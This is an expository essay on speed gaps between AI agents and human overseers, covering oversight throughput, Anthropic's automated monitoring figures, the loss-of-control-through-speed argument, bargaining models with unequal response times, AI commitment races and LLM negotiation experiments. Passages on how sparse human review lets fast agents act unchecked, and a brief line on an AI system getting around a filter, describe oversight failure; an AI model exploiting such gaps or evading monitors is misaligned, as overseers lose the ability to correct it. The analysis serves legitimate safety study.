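# Negotiating with machines that run much faster than people: timing gaps and the institutions that bridge them

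## What a timing gap is and how large it is

A timing gap is the difference between the times two parties need to observe, decide and respond. It matters whenever a fast party and a slow one have to bargain, reach an agreement or supervise each other. Today the gap that attracts the most concern is between AI systems and the people who oversee them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised this concern before today's AI systems existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that people and machines work on two time scales that "do not gear together without serious difficulties". The most capable machines he could point to were checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play.

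Wiener's argument requires only that a machine be faster than its maker, not cleverer. A faster machine can finish a task before anyone understands how it did it, and even sound criticism then comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop. A working off switch doesn't solve the problem, because an operator who cannot keep pace with the data going into the machine may not know when to use it. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves are healthy but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

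Timing gaps can be much longer than fractions of a second. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He also held that a timing gap causes trouble whichever side is slower. An individual scientist moves faster than science as a whole, where fifty years count as a day, and sees too little of the process to judge whether it serves the ends he cares about.

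### Latency, throughput and speed ratio

"Speed" can mean several quantities, which don't always change together. Latency is the time between a message or event and the response to it. Throughput is how many messages, decisions or actions a party handles per unit of time. The speed ratio is the slow party's response time divided by the fast party's.

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through a series of its own actions. If an agent acts every 2 seconds and a human reviewer needs 5 minutes to check one action, the timing gap is 298 seconds, the speed ratio is 300/2 = 150, and the agent takes 150 actions during each review. A hundred copies of the agent would together take 50 actions a second, or 15,000 per review, but the latency and speed ratio would stay the same because each copy would still need 2 seconds per action.

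The same holds for human reviewers. With 150 of them, an employer could check every action of one agent, and with 15,000 it could keep up with all hundred agents. But hiring more reviewers would not get any single action checked in less than 5 minutes, unless they could split one review between them. More staff, or checking only a sample, can therefore relieve a shortage of throughput, but when latency is long, an action must either wait for the reviewer or go ahead unchecked.

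The ratio alone can also be misleading. A program that responds in 1 millisecond and one that takes 150 have the same speed ratio as the agent and its reviewer, but the slower program is at no disadvantage if the matter they are dealing with takes a minute to unfold.

### How fast people are

People need a minimum amount of time to respond, and that minimum rises with the difficulty of the choice. The brain needs up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image before it starts to decide or move, according to *Artificial Stupidity*. The psychologist Hick found in 1952 that reaction time grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of options, which *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* interprets as a constant rate of information gain. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) timed people's responses to sequences of stimuli and found that each additional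 bit of information (one bit is what a fair yes-or-no choice carries) added about 32 milliseconds. At that rate, responding to one of eight equally likely stimuli takes about 64 milliseconds longer than responding to one of two. These are button-pressing tasks, and reviewing a contract or a change to a program takes much longer.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech researchers Zheng and Meister, is the source of the throughput figure that people now quote most. It puts human information throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a gigabit per second. Jack Clark lists some of the paper's cases in issue 384 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*: 10 bits per second for typing, 11.8 for competitive Rubik's cube solvers, 5 for one memory contest and 18 for memorising a deck of cards.

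Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits per second sounds implausibly low, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* notes that they expected it to upset many people. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains, the figure covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist hits, but not the path the finger took. Other ways of counting give different results. Speech runs at about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds and about 13 if one counts words, according to estimates collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) gives about 50 for attention and cognitive control, within a range of 2 to 100. These estimates measure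 different things and shouldn't be averaged, but none of them puts deliberate human processing much above 100 bits per second.

How much a person can read sets a more practical limit on oversight. Someone who reads two books a week for 70 years finishes 7,280 books, which *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) takes as a reasonable bound for a lifetime. If a book has 90,000 words, this very committed reader reads 180,000 words a week.

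### How fast AI systems are in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a count of its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from that platform, its agents made roughly 370 decisions a second.

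Each agent, however, made a decision only about every 80 seconds, which is not a superhuman pace. The agents surely acted in quick bursts between long waits for a test or a computing job to finish, but the average suggests that the volume of decisions is what overwhelms a human reviewer at Anthropic, and that this volume comes mostly from the number of agents. If each decision left a record of only twenty words, one month's records would fill about 220,000 books, which would take thirty lifetimes to read at two books a week. Anthropic would need around half a million full-time reviewers to spend 5 minutes on every decision.

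Anthropic uses machines for most of the checking instead. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about 21,000 decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Software selects about 50 cases a week for a person to review. At a billion decisions a month, that is one human review for every four or five million decisions. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many bad decisions passed both systems.

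Running agents in parallel also changes how much work gets done in a calendar week. In April 2026 Anthropic set nine agents to work on an open-ended AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap in the task over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If the agents shared the hours equally, each ran for about 89 hours, or a little under four days of continuous running, which is not far from the researchers' week. The result comes from one task, which Anthropic picked.

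Some figures that look like speeds actually measure task length or session length. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it, so the figure describes the size of job the model can manage, and the model may need far less time. In the longest sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. An agent that acts every 2 seconds would take 1,350 actions in 45 minutes.

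### Thought, action and development

How fast a system thinks is different from how fast its decisions change anything in the world, and from how fast each generation of AI replaces the last. A model could reach decisions a thousand times faster than a person and still wait a week for a laboratory result. A company could double the pace at which its models improve without any model answering more quickly.

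The best evidence on development again concerns Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives METR's main estimate, which is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most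 informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even with a generous discount for self-reporting, that is far above 1.9. Faster work produces a smaller speedup in overall progress, and people who study the question disagree about how much smaller. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* guesses that labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double overall AI progress. Anthropic thinks doubling would take a far larger gain.

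### Whether speed alone takes control away

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), by the research group AI Impacts, has four steps. Advancing AI may change technology and society very rapidly. Faster change leaves people less able to meaningfully control events, because they need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their own standards. The illustration is a car, as it was for Wiener. A car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers while the driver reacts, and even perfect brakes would not shorten that part.

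AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates the gap with slow-motion footage of a station in which the passengers barely move. He asks viewers to imagine AI systems all over the world that think and act ten million times faster than humans. To such systems, people would look something like plants or rocks. One human second would be equivalent to 116 days for them, and a 5-minute review to 95 years.

The factor of ten million appears to come from dividing a chip's clock rate, about a billion cycles per second, by the rate at which a neuron can fire, about a hundred times per second. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because a large model needs an enormous number of cycles to produce anything. Some of Critch's readers proposed a factor of 100 as more plausible and thought the argument still held. At 100, the 5-minute review gives the machine the equivalent of a little over eight hours,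 or about a working day, to act while the reviewer reads.

A more serious objection is that even a machine that thinks fast can't act equally fast, because physical processes, experiments and other people hold it to human time. A cell culture grows at its own rate. A drone that moved 100 times faster would need something like 10,000 times the energy, since kinetic energy rises with the square of velocity. Anyone the system has to persuade still listens at the speed of speech. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup in such cases. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When thinking takes up 90% of a job, a thinker ten million times faster finishes the job only about ten times faster. When it takes up half, the job gets done about twice as fast. This effect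 has already appeared at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code and wants the world to have an AI pause button*.

The reply has several parts, and I don't think they are equally good.

Waiting for physical processes slows both sides, but a system that thinks 100 times faster still gets 100 times as much thought between experiments. A rival who could think for only four days a year would be in a bad position even if everyone's experiments took equally long. The extra thought helps only as far as it can replace data, though, and in much of science it can't replace much. The argument from parallel work is stronger. A system that speaks at ordinary human speed can hold thousands of conversations at once, so slow listeners limit its latency but not its throughput. Much of what matters also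 now happens in software, messages and payments, with little physical process to wait for.

The objection shows that thinking ten million times faster does not make events move ten million times faster, but it barely changes the problem facing the reviewer of 30,000 agents. AI Impacts lists other doubts. It is unclear how much deliberate steering has ever contributed to the survival of civilisation, and the same argument seems to condemn many other technologies. AI may speed up the detection of dangers as well as the dangers themselves. Anthropic's monitor, which answers in seconds, is an example, though its human overseers then depend on a second fast system that they cannot follow in real time either.

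A fast system is limited to human speed only while it depends on people. A company that removes the human step from a process will usually outpace one that keeps it, so both have a reason to remove it. Where a rule requires a person's consent before anything happens, the fast party has to wait, and who bears the burden of the delay is a question for bargaining theory.

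## Who gains from speed in bargaining theory

When a fast party has to wait for a slow one to agree, both usually lose something. Economists who study bargaining treat this loss as the main reason people settle at all, but their models differ on which side it favours. In the best-known model, a party that replies a thousand times faster can take nearly everything, while in a model with a deadline the slower party wins. The result depends largely on what happens while nobody acts, since a deal may lose value or a position that someone took earlier may come into force.

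### Offers and counter-offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes two players dividing a pie of size 1. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. A player who refuses makes the next proposal, and this can go on forever. Neither has to stand by earlier offers. They have a reason to agree only because each would rather have a given slice now than later.

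Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value to both players with each round, and whoever proposes can expect to keep a share *x*. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, so refusing is worth 0.9*x* today. The proposer therefore offers exactly 0.9*x* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, which makes *x* about 52.6%. The players agree at once. The small advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter.

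Rubinstein also proved that rational players could reach no other outcome. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a short proof by Shaked and Sutton. Let *M* be the most and *m* the least that a proposer gets in any equilibrium, where "equilibrium" excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. A responder can get at most 0.9*M* by refusing, so a proposer can always secure 1 − 0.9*M*, and *m* is at least that large. A responder can always get at least 0.9*m* by refusing, so *M* is at most 1 − 0.9*m*. So *M* − *m* is no more than 0.9 times itself, which is possible only if *M* and *m* are equal.

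In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the more patient player does better. This advantage comes from patience rather than speed, because both players take turns at the same fixed interval.

### Unequal response times

The extension to unequal response times that follows is a fresh derivation from Rubinstein's argument, not a published result.

Call the fast party F and the slow one S. Each has a discount rate *r*, the rate at which a deal loses value to it, and needs a time *D* to come back with a counter-offer. Over that time a deal keeps a fraction exp(−*rD*) of its value. Write *f* for this fraction in F's case and *s* in S's. Let *x* be F's share when F proposes and *y* be S's share when S proposes. S can refuse F's offer and get *y* after its own delay, so F has to leave S a share *sy*, and 1 − *x* = *sy*. In the same way, 1 − *y* = *fx*. Putting the two together gives

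*x* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *fs*).

For short delays 1 − exp(−*rD*) is very close to *rD*, and the formula becomes

F's share ≈ (S's *rD*) / (F's *rD* + S's *rD*).

The outcome depends only on what each party loses during its *own* response time. F's loss while it waits for S has no effect, because S refuses an offer only when it can get more by refusing, and F's loss during the wait doesn't change what S can get afterwards.

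Suppose the two parties are dividing $1 million and both discount at 5% a year. F replies in 1 second and S in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. F is 1,000 times faster, so it gets 1,000/1,001 of the money, or about 99.9%, and S gets about $1,000.

At an even split, S would lose about 79 cents of value over its 17 minutes by refusing its half, while F would lose less than a tenth of a cent over its second. F can therefore ask for a little more, and S does better to accept. F can keep raising its demand until both sides would lose the same amount by refusing, which happens only when F has nearly everything. F counters so quickly that S's proposals barely constrain it, which puts F almost in the position of a party that makes all the offers.

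The theory itself gives a reason to doubt that anyone would give up half a million dollars over 79 cents. Binmore and colleagues point out that the solution may not be unique when the parties can't divide the pie finely enough. If they can split a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay costs each of them less than one cent in the dollar, then any division is an equilibrium. The same holds for the million dollars if the parties haggle in steps of $10. A round of delay costs S at most $1.59, so S can credibly refuse to give up another $10, whatever the current split. Binmore and colleagues judge that money is usually divisible enough to avoid this problem, but it could arise quite often when response times are seconds or minutes. Laboratory experiments give another reason for doubt, because people in them do not always exploit an impatient opponent.

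The split also changes completely if F is a sped-up twin of S, the same mind running a thousand times faster. The twin is as impatient as S per second of *experienced* time, so it is 1,000 times as impatient per second on the clock. The money loses the same share of its value to the twin during its one-second reply as it does to S during S's 17-minute reply, so they split it evenly. While S prepares a counter-offer, the twin waits for what feels like eleven and a half days, but this wait gives S no further advantage.

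### What makes an AI impatient

Whether F gets 99.9% or half thus depends on why it is in a hurry. An AI system that bargains for a company takes on the company's reasons to settle, such as interest on money or stock going out of date, and these depend on calendar time. The system itself needn't lose anything by waiting, since its operator can suspend it between messages. Equal impatience per clock second is therefore the better assumption for such a system. The twin is a better model of a simulated human mind, which might find eleven days of silence hard to bear. It also fits a system whose operator gives it a budget of computing steps but no closing date, since its patience is then measured in steps.

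The risk that negotiations will break down also gives parties a reason to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this risk with impatience. Whether speed matters depends on the source of the breakdown risk. If a rival buyer could turn up at any minute, the risk grows with clock time for both parties, and F again gets nearly everything because S's replies take far longer. But if every refusal carries a 1% chance that the other side loses its temper and leaves, refusing is equally dangerous for F and S. Response times then don't matter, and two otherwise similar parties split the pie evenly.

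Running costs produce the most lopsided results. Rubinstein showed that if each player pays a fixed sum per round and the first proposer pays less, the first proposer gets the whole pie. When response times differ, each player's cost per round is the cost of one reply. A human negotiator who earns $60 an hour costs about $17 for a 1,000-second reply. An AI system could cost $6,000 an hour to run and a one-second reply would still cost less than $2, so as first proposer it would get the whole pie. If the two costs per reply are equal, many outcomes are possible, and if they are also small, some of those outcomes involve refused offers and delay.

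These calculations assume that each side knows how much the other loses by waiting. When it doesn't, delay can carry information. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* analyses sellers who alone know how much they value what they are selling. A seller who values the item highly gains little from a sale, so she loses little by holding out, and her willingness to wait makes her high price believable. A timing gap makes this signal harder to interpret. A ten-minute pause from a system that can reply in a second is probably deliberate, but the same pause from a person may only mean that she is still reading.

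### How the slower side can win before a deadline

In Rubinstein's model, nothing happens until the players agree. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) studies revision games instead. Each player prepares an action that the other can see, and the actions in place at a fixed deadline take effect. Until then, the players get chances to change their actions at random moments, and one player may get more chances than the other. The paper's real-world example is the half-hour before some stock exchanges open, when traders can post, change and withdraw orders in full view of one another, but only the orders still standing at the opening count.

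Suppose F and S each prefer their own plan, but neither gets anything unless both choose the same one. This is one of the games in the paper, with new labels.

| | F prepares S's plan | F prepares F's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **S prepares S's plan** | S gets 2, F gets 1 | both get 0 |
| **S prepares F's plan** | both get 0 | S gets 1, F gets 2 |

Suppose S gets a chance to revise once an hour on average, and F a thousand times an hour. Suppose also that shortly before the deadline, each is still holding out for its own plan.

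If S gives in, it gets 1. If S holds out, F will almost certainly get the next chance to revise, and with so little time left F will switch to S's plan to avoid getting 0. S then gets 2. The risk is that nobody gets another chance in time. Holding out is worth it as long as that risk is below about a half, which is true whenever more than about 2.5 seconds remain.

F is worse off. If it holds out, the probability that S moves before F can move again is only about one in a thousand, so F will almost certainly face the same choice with less time left. Holding out is therefore worth almost nothing to F, and the risk of ending with 0 makes it give in unless more than about 25 seconds remain.

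Between 25 and 2.5 seconds before the deadline, F would give in and S would not. F can foresee this, so it has no reason to hold out earlier either. If the deadline is far enough away, F adopts S's plan long before then and keeps to it.

S wins because it can't easily revise its choice. A fast party always has one more chance to avoid the mismatch, and both parties know it will use that chance. Calcagno and colleagues prove that, apart from a knife-edge case, games of this kind have a single equilibrium, and the winner is the player who can hold out in a mismatch until closer to the deadline. A player can also hold out longer if a mismatch hurts her less or if she would gain less by giving in. In one of their other examples, the payoffs favour one player when both revise equally often. Their formulas imply that she loses this advantage once she revises over a third more often than her opponent.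 They also imply that a player who is slow enough relative to her opponent wins whatever the payoffs.

The result depends on conditions that a real negotiation may not meet. F must be able to see what S has prepared, because F won't give way to a position it doesn't know about. The two must also revise at different moments, because either plan can survive if nearly all their chances to revise come simultaneously. The most important condition for a very slow party is that the deadline leaves it time to take up its position. If the deadline is ten minutes away and both parties start on F's plan, S has only about a 15% chance of getting to revise, and F will probably win.

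A slow party may also lose track of how much time is left. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) finds that this, too, can give it bargaining power. The paper's bargainers choose between two courses of action and can't pay each other compensation. A bargainer who doesn't know how much time is left may rationally refuse a final offer just before the deadline, hoping for a better one. The other party foresees this and makes a concession to keep the talks from failing. This works only if the confusion is real, or at least convincing.

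### The Red King

Slowness can also be an advantage in evolution, where nobody plans anything. In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied mutualisms, relationships that benefit both species, and found that the slower-evolving species can get more of the benefit. Biologists usually expect the faster one to have the advantage, in line with the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species locked in a contest do better if they evolve fast.

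*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) restates the model as a small game. Each population contains some individuals that demand the larger share and others that yield. When a demander meets a yielder, the demander gets 2 and the yielder gets 1. Two demanders get nothing, and two yielders get *k* each, where *k* is between 0 and 2. In each population, the type that earns more becomes more common, and this happens faster in one population than in the other. The slower population reaches its preferred outcome from more starting points if *k* is above 1, and the faster one does if *k* is below 1.

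An example in which both populations start out half demanders and half yielders shows why. With *k* at 1.5, a yielder earns 1.25 on average and a demander 1, so yielding spreads in both populations, but faster in the fast one. Once most of the fast population yields, demanding pays better in the slow population, which ends up with the larger share. With *k* at 0, a demander still earns 1 but a yielder earns only 0.5, so demanding spreads first. The fast population soon consists mostly of demanders, so the slow one has to yield and the fast one gets the larger share.

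When *k* is 0, this is the same as the earlier two-plans game, yet the slower party won that one. It won because F can predict how a standoff would end, and so gives way before a deadline. A population of butterflies or bacteria lacks this foresight and responds only to what works now. Which result applies to an AI system may therefore depend on whether it reasons about its opponent or, like a simple pricing program, adjusts to whatever worked last time.

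In a book chapter of the same name, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) explain the effect as a kind of commitment. A species that evolves slowly can in effect make threats and stand by them, because it can't easily change course. Veller and colleagues then asked what "slow" has to mean for this to work. They modelled finite populations with rare mutations, so that a pair of species can move from one outcome to the other over a very long time. In the long run, generation length made no difference to which species came out ahead in a mutualism, which complicates the comparison with clock speed. The strength of natural selection and the size of the population mattered instead, and the direction of the effect reversed. With *k* clearly below 1, weaker selection or a smaller population now brought an advantage, and with *k* above 1 it brought a disadvantage. For a bargainer, the closest equivalent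 of weak selection is a muted response to incentives. This need not match reply speed, since a stubborn negotiator may reply within a second and an accommodating one may take a week.

The Red King effect also depends on other details. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can each move the advantage from one side to the other. *Mutualism and Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Gokhale, 2013) shows that the slower species' advantage need not appear when more than two individuals interact at once. So it would be rash to infer from the Red King effect that slow institutions generally do well against fast machines.

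### The race to commit first

Slowness helps by making a position hard to abandon. For example, an online seller that can reprice only once a week has to hold its price while a rival can change its own every hour. A fast party could get the same benefit by deliberately binding itself. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, provided the other driver can still steer.

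The economist Thomas Schelling doubted how often people can bind themselves to a demand. Binmore and colleagues build their theory on the same doubt, so in it an opponent can ignore a "final offer" unless the bargainer would gain by sticking to it. An AI system, however, might be able to bind itself by changing its own code so that it never accepts less than a 60% share, then letting the other side inspect the code. If both sides can do this, each has a reason to commit before the other does, which people who study conflict between AI systems call a commitment race. The danger is that both commit at once, or that each commits before it has thought properly. For example, two systems might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but hold slightly different ideas of what is fair and discover this only when neither can back down.

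Committing first helps F only if S learns of the commitment in time to adjust. F can think and commit while S is still reading the first message. But suppose F commits to 60% at midnight, and S commits to 50% at nine in the morning before opening its mail. F gains nothing from being nine hours earlier, because the two demands add up to more than 100% and neither side can back down. The outcome depends on how much each side has learned about the other when it commits.

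*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) builds this into a model in which two AI systems first prepare and then bargain. While preparing, each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, and spend time thinking or improving its abilities. News of a commitment may take time to arrive. Bargaining begins once each system knows the full procedure, or program, that the other has committed to. If they lock in incompatible demands, each does whatever it said it would do without a deal, which may mean walking away or fighting.

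Two features of this model weaken the advantage of speed. First, programs can be conditional, so a system may commit to accept 50% and to respond in a set way to anyone who demands more, regardless of when the demand arrived. Second, a system that can't yet make the commitment it wants can close its channel in the meantime, so that an early demand can't influence it. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because the other side may do the same. The model maps possible outcomes but doesn't predict who wins. It leaves out reputation, private information and the choices of human developers, and it doesn't assume that the two systems reach an equilibrium.

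A conditional policy can remove the advantage of making an early demand. Suppose F demands $6 out of $10 and S thinks $5 is fair. S accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, and if it refuses, both get nothing. F's demand then earns it slightly less than $5 on average, so F would do at least as well by asking for $5. This holds however early F committed to its demand, provided F knew or could work out how S would respond. The policy also loses S money, since S sometimes refuses $4 and gets nothing. If F sincerely believes that $6 is its fair share, the two will lose about one deal in six without either changing its behavior.

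Nobody has a general solution to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, could avoid the problem by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. By 16 April 2025 its author had found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still hoped, more modestly, that the scheme could stop a small clash between two commitments from ending in disaster. Another idea is to keep every commitment provisional for a fixed time, after which each party confirms or withdraws its own in light of what the others did. If S could read and reply within that time, F would lose much of its head start, although the end of the period could set off another race.

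### When speed helps, hurts or makes no difference

Speed helps most when refusing an offer causes delay, delay hurts both sides equally, and the slow party has no good alternative. A good alternative for S limits F's 99.9% share more than anything else. Binmore and colleagues describe a version of the alternating-offers model in which a player who has just refused an offer can leave and take the best deal available elsewhere. If that deal is worth less than she could get by bargaining, it has no effect. If it is worth more, the other player has to match it. So if S can leave for a deal worth 40% of the pie, F has to give S 40%, and F's speed affects only who gets the other 60%.

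When the parties can leave also matters. If a player can also leave right after the other side refuses her offer, as in binding deals made quickly over the telephone, she can present that offer as her last. In some equilibria the other side believes her, and in others it doesn't. Fast electronic negotiation may be closer to this case than to two people bargaining at a table.

Speed also helps in pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. For example, a parasite evolves to match its host while the host evolves to escape. Veller and colleagues find that faster evolution by any means is an advantage in such conflicts in the long run, with no Red King exception. An AI system that tries to get around a filter and a team that keeps updating the filter are in much the same position.

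Speed hurts a party that plans ahead when positions stand until someone changes them, a deadline is coming, and both sides know which of them will still be able to move. It hurts a party that only adapts when its first adjustments are concessions.

Speed does not affect the split when impatience rises in step with it, as with the sped-up twin, or when the risk of breakdown depends on the number of refusals rather than the time they take. Who is faster also matters little when both sides want the same thing. Calcagno and colleagues show that if two players share a best outcome, they will almost certainly reach it in a long enough revision game, however often each can revise. With three or more players, if one revises far more often than all the others, the theorem guarantees the best outcome only when the players' interests almost coincide.

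For a human overseer, the starting position and the alternative to a deal may matter more than how much faster the machine is. Suppose an AI agent wants to change a company's software and a human reviews the change. If the change needs her approval, she can leave the software as it is, and the value of that option limits what the agent can gain by repeatedly revising its request. If the change goes ahead at six o'clock unless she blocks it, the agent's plan is the starting position, and her slowness makes her less likely to review it in time.

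## Bargaining experiments under time pressure

The four experiments below help show whether people and AI systems behave as bargaining theory assumes, but none directly tests what the theory predicts about speed. A direct test would pair a fast bargainer with a slow one, vary the speed ratio and record who gets more. One experiment varied how quickly people could react, but always equally for both sides. The others varied what the bargainers knew about a deadline, whether the opponent was a person or a machine, and the order in which offers arrived.

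### Cooperation when both sides react quickly

In the early 1990s, airlines began to use a computer system that let them change fares rapidly and monitor their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) studied the underlying question in the laboratory, testing whether people cooperate more when they can react to each other quickly.

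The experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points per minute. If only one player defected, the defector earned 14 or 18, depending on the version, and the cooperator earned nothing. Mutual defection earned each player 4 or 8, also depending on the version. A player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

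Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played at least 32 rounds of 60 seconds each, changing anonymous partners after every round. In some sessions, they could change their choice at any moment and saw their partner's changes almost at once. In others, the minute was divided into eight steps, and they saw their partner's choice only at the end of each step. In a third group, only one choice counted for the whole minute. The table shows the median share of the minute during which both players cooperated, after the first 12 rounds.

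| Payoff for defecting alone | Payoff if both defect | Free switching | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

When players could switch freely, the median retaliation took 0.62 seconds, so a defector earned the higher payoff only briefly. A player who started cooperating also risked little, because they could switch back at once if their partner didn't follow. Of the pairs that did not begin the minute in mutual cooperation, 95% reached it, typically within three seconds, and most kept it up until the last few seconds.

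Standard theory predicts that this cooperation should collapse. Both players know that defecting pays at the very end, so each wants to defect slightly before the other, and this reasoning runs back to the start. Friedman and Oprea attribute the cooperation to players' tolerance for small losses. Suppose a player cooperates until her partner defects, and needs a fraction τ of the minute to react. With payoffs of 18 and 4, she misses an extra 8 points per minute for a time τ compared with a perfectly timed defection, and she earns nothing instead of 4 points per minute while she reacts. Her loss is at most 12τ points, which is 0.12 points when τ is 1% of the minute but 1.5 points when the minute is divided into eight steps and she has to wait for the next one.

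Friedman and Oprea used this reasoning and an assumption about how players spread out their defections to derive a formula for the median cooperation rate. For these payoffs, the rate is about 1 − 4.24τ, which gives 96% for free switching and 47% for eight steps. The observed rates were 89% and 50%. The researchers then ran new sessions with between two and 60 steps per minute. As the formula predicts, cooperation never took hold with two or four steps, and it rose almost linearly towards the free-switching level as the steps shortened to one second. This was a demanding test, but the same approach allows many other equilibria, and the stakes were low, at 5 cents a point.

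Speed benefited both players here without giving either an advantage. Third parties may still lose, as passengers did in the airline case.

### Language models that lose track of the clock

A deadline puts pressure on a bargainer only if the bargainer notices it approaching. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language models, one as hiring manager and the other as candidate, negotiate several issues in a job contract, such as salary and start date. Neither model knew how much the other valued each issue. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and the simulation deducted time for each message at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute, so a typical message of about 90 words used 36 seconds.

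In half of the 600 main negotiations, the models learned only the total time, at the start. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which then powered ChatGPT, reached a deal in 12 of these 300 negotiations, or 4%. In the other half, each message came with the number of seconds remaining, and the number of deals rose to 97, or 32%. The opening offers were worth practically the same in both conditions and the conversations were about equally long. But for an offer of the same value under the same deadline, the odds that a model accepted were more than six times as high with the countdown.

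When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine messages, the same model closed between 98% and 100% of deals, so the negotiation itself was not too hard for it.

The researchers conclude that language models lack temporal awareness, meaning that the models don't track elapsed time and adjust their strategy to it. One of their tests shows that the lack of a clock is only part of the problem. Every message in this test included a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the model should act with urgency, but didn't state how much time was left. This reminder produced more deals than an exact countdown, with which the model had ended 68% of negotiations without a deal. The model apparently struggled to work out what the remaining seconds meant for its next move. Even without a countdown, it could have estimated the time from the speaking rate given in its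 instructions.

The countdown helped most when time was short but long enough to reach a deal. With a 30-second limit and no speaking delay, it raised the share of pairs that reached a deal from 1% to 84%. With two minutes or more, nearly every pair reached a deal with or without the countdown.

Results also varied between models. The countdown had a statistically significant effect in five of ten set-ups. GPT-4.1 closed 45% of deals without it and 72% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off closed none in either condition, so its result is weak evidence about its sense of time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, closed about 31% in both conditions without reasoning. With reasoning switched on, it closed 0% and 3%, because it spent so long thinking before each message that it ran out of time after a few turns.

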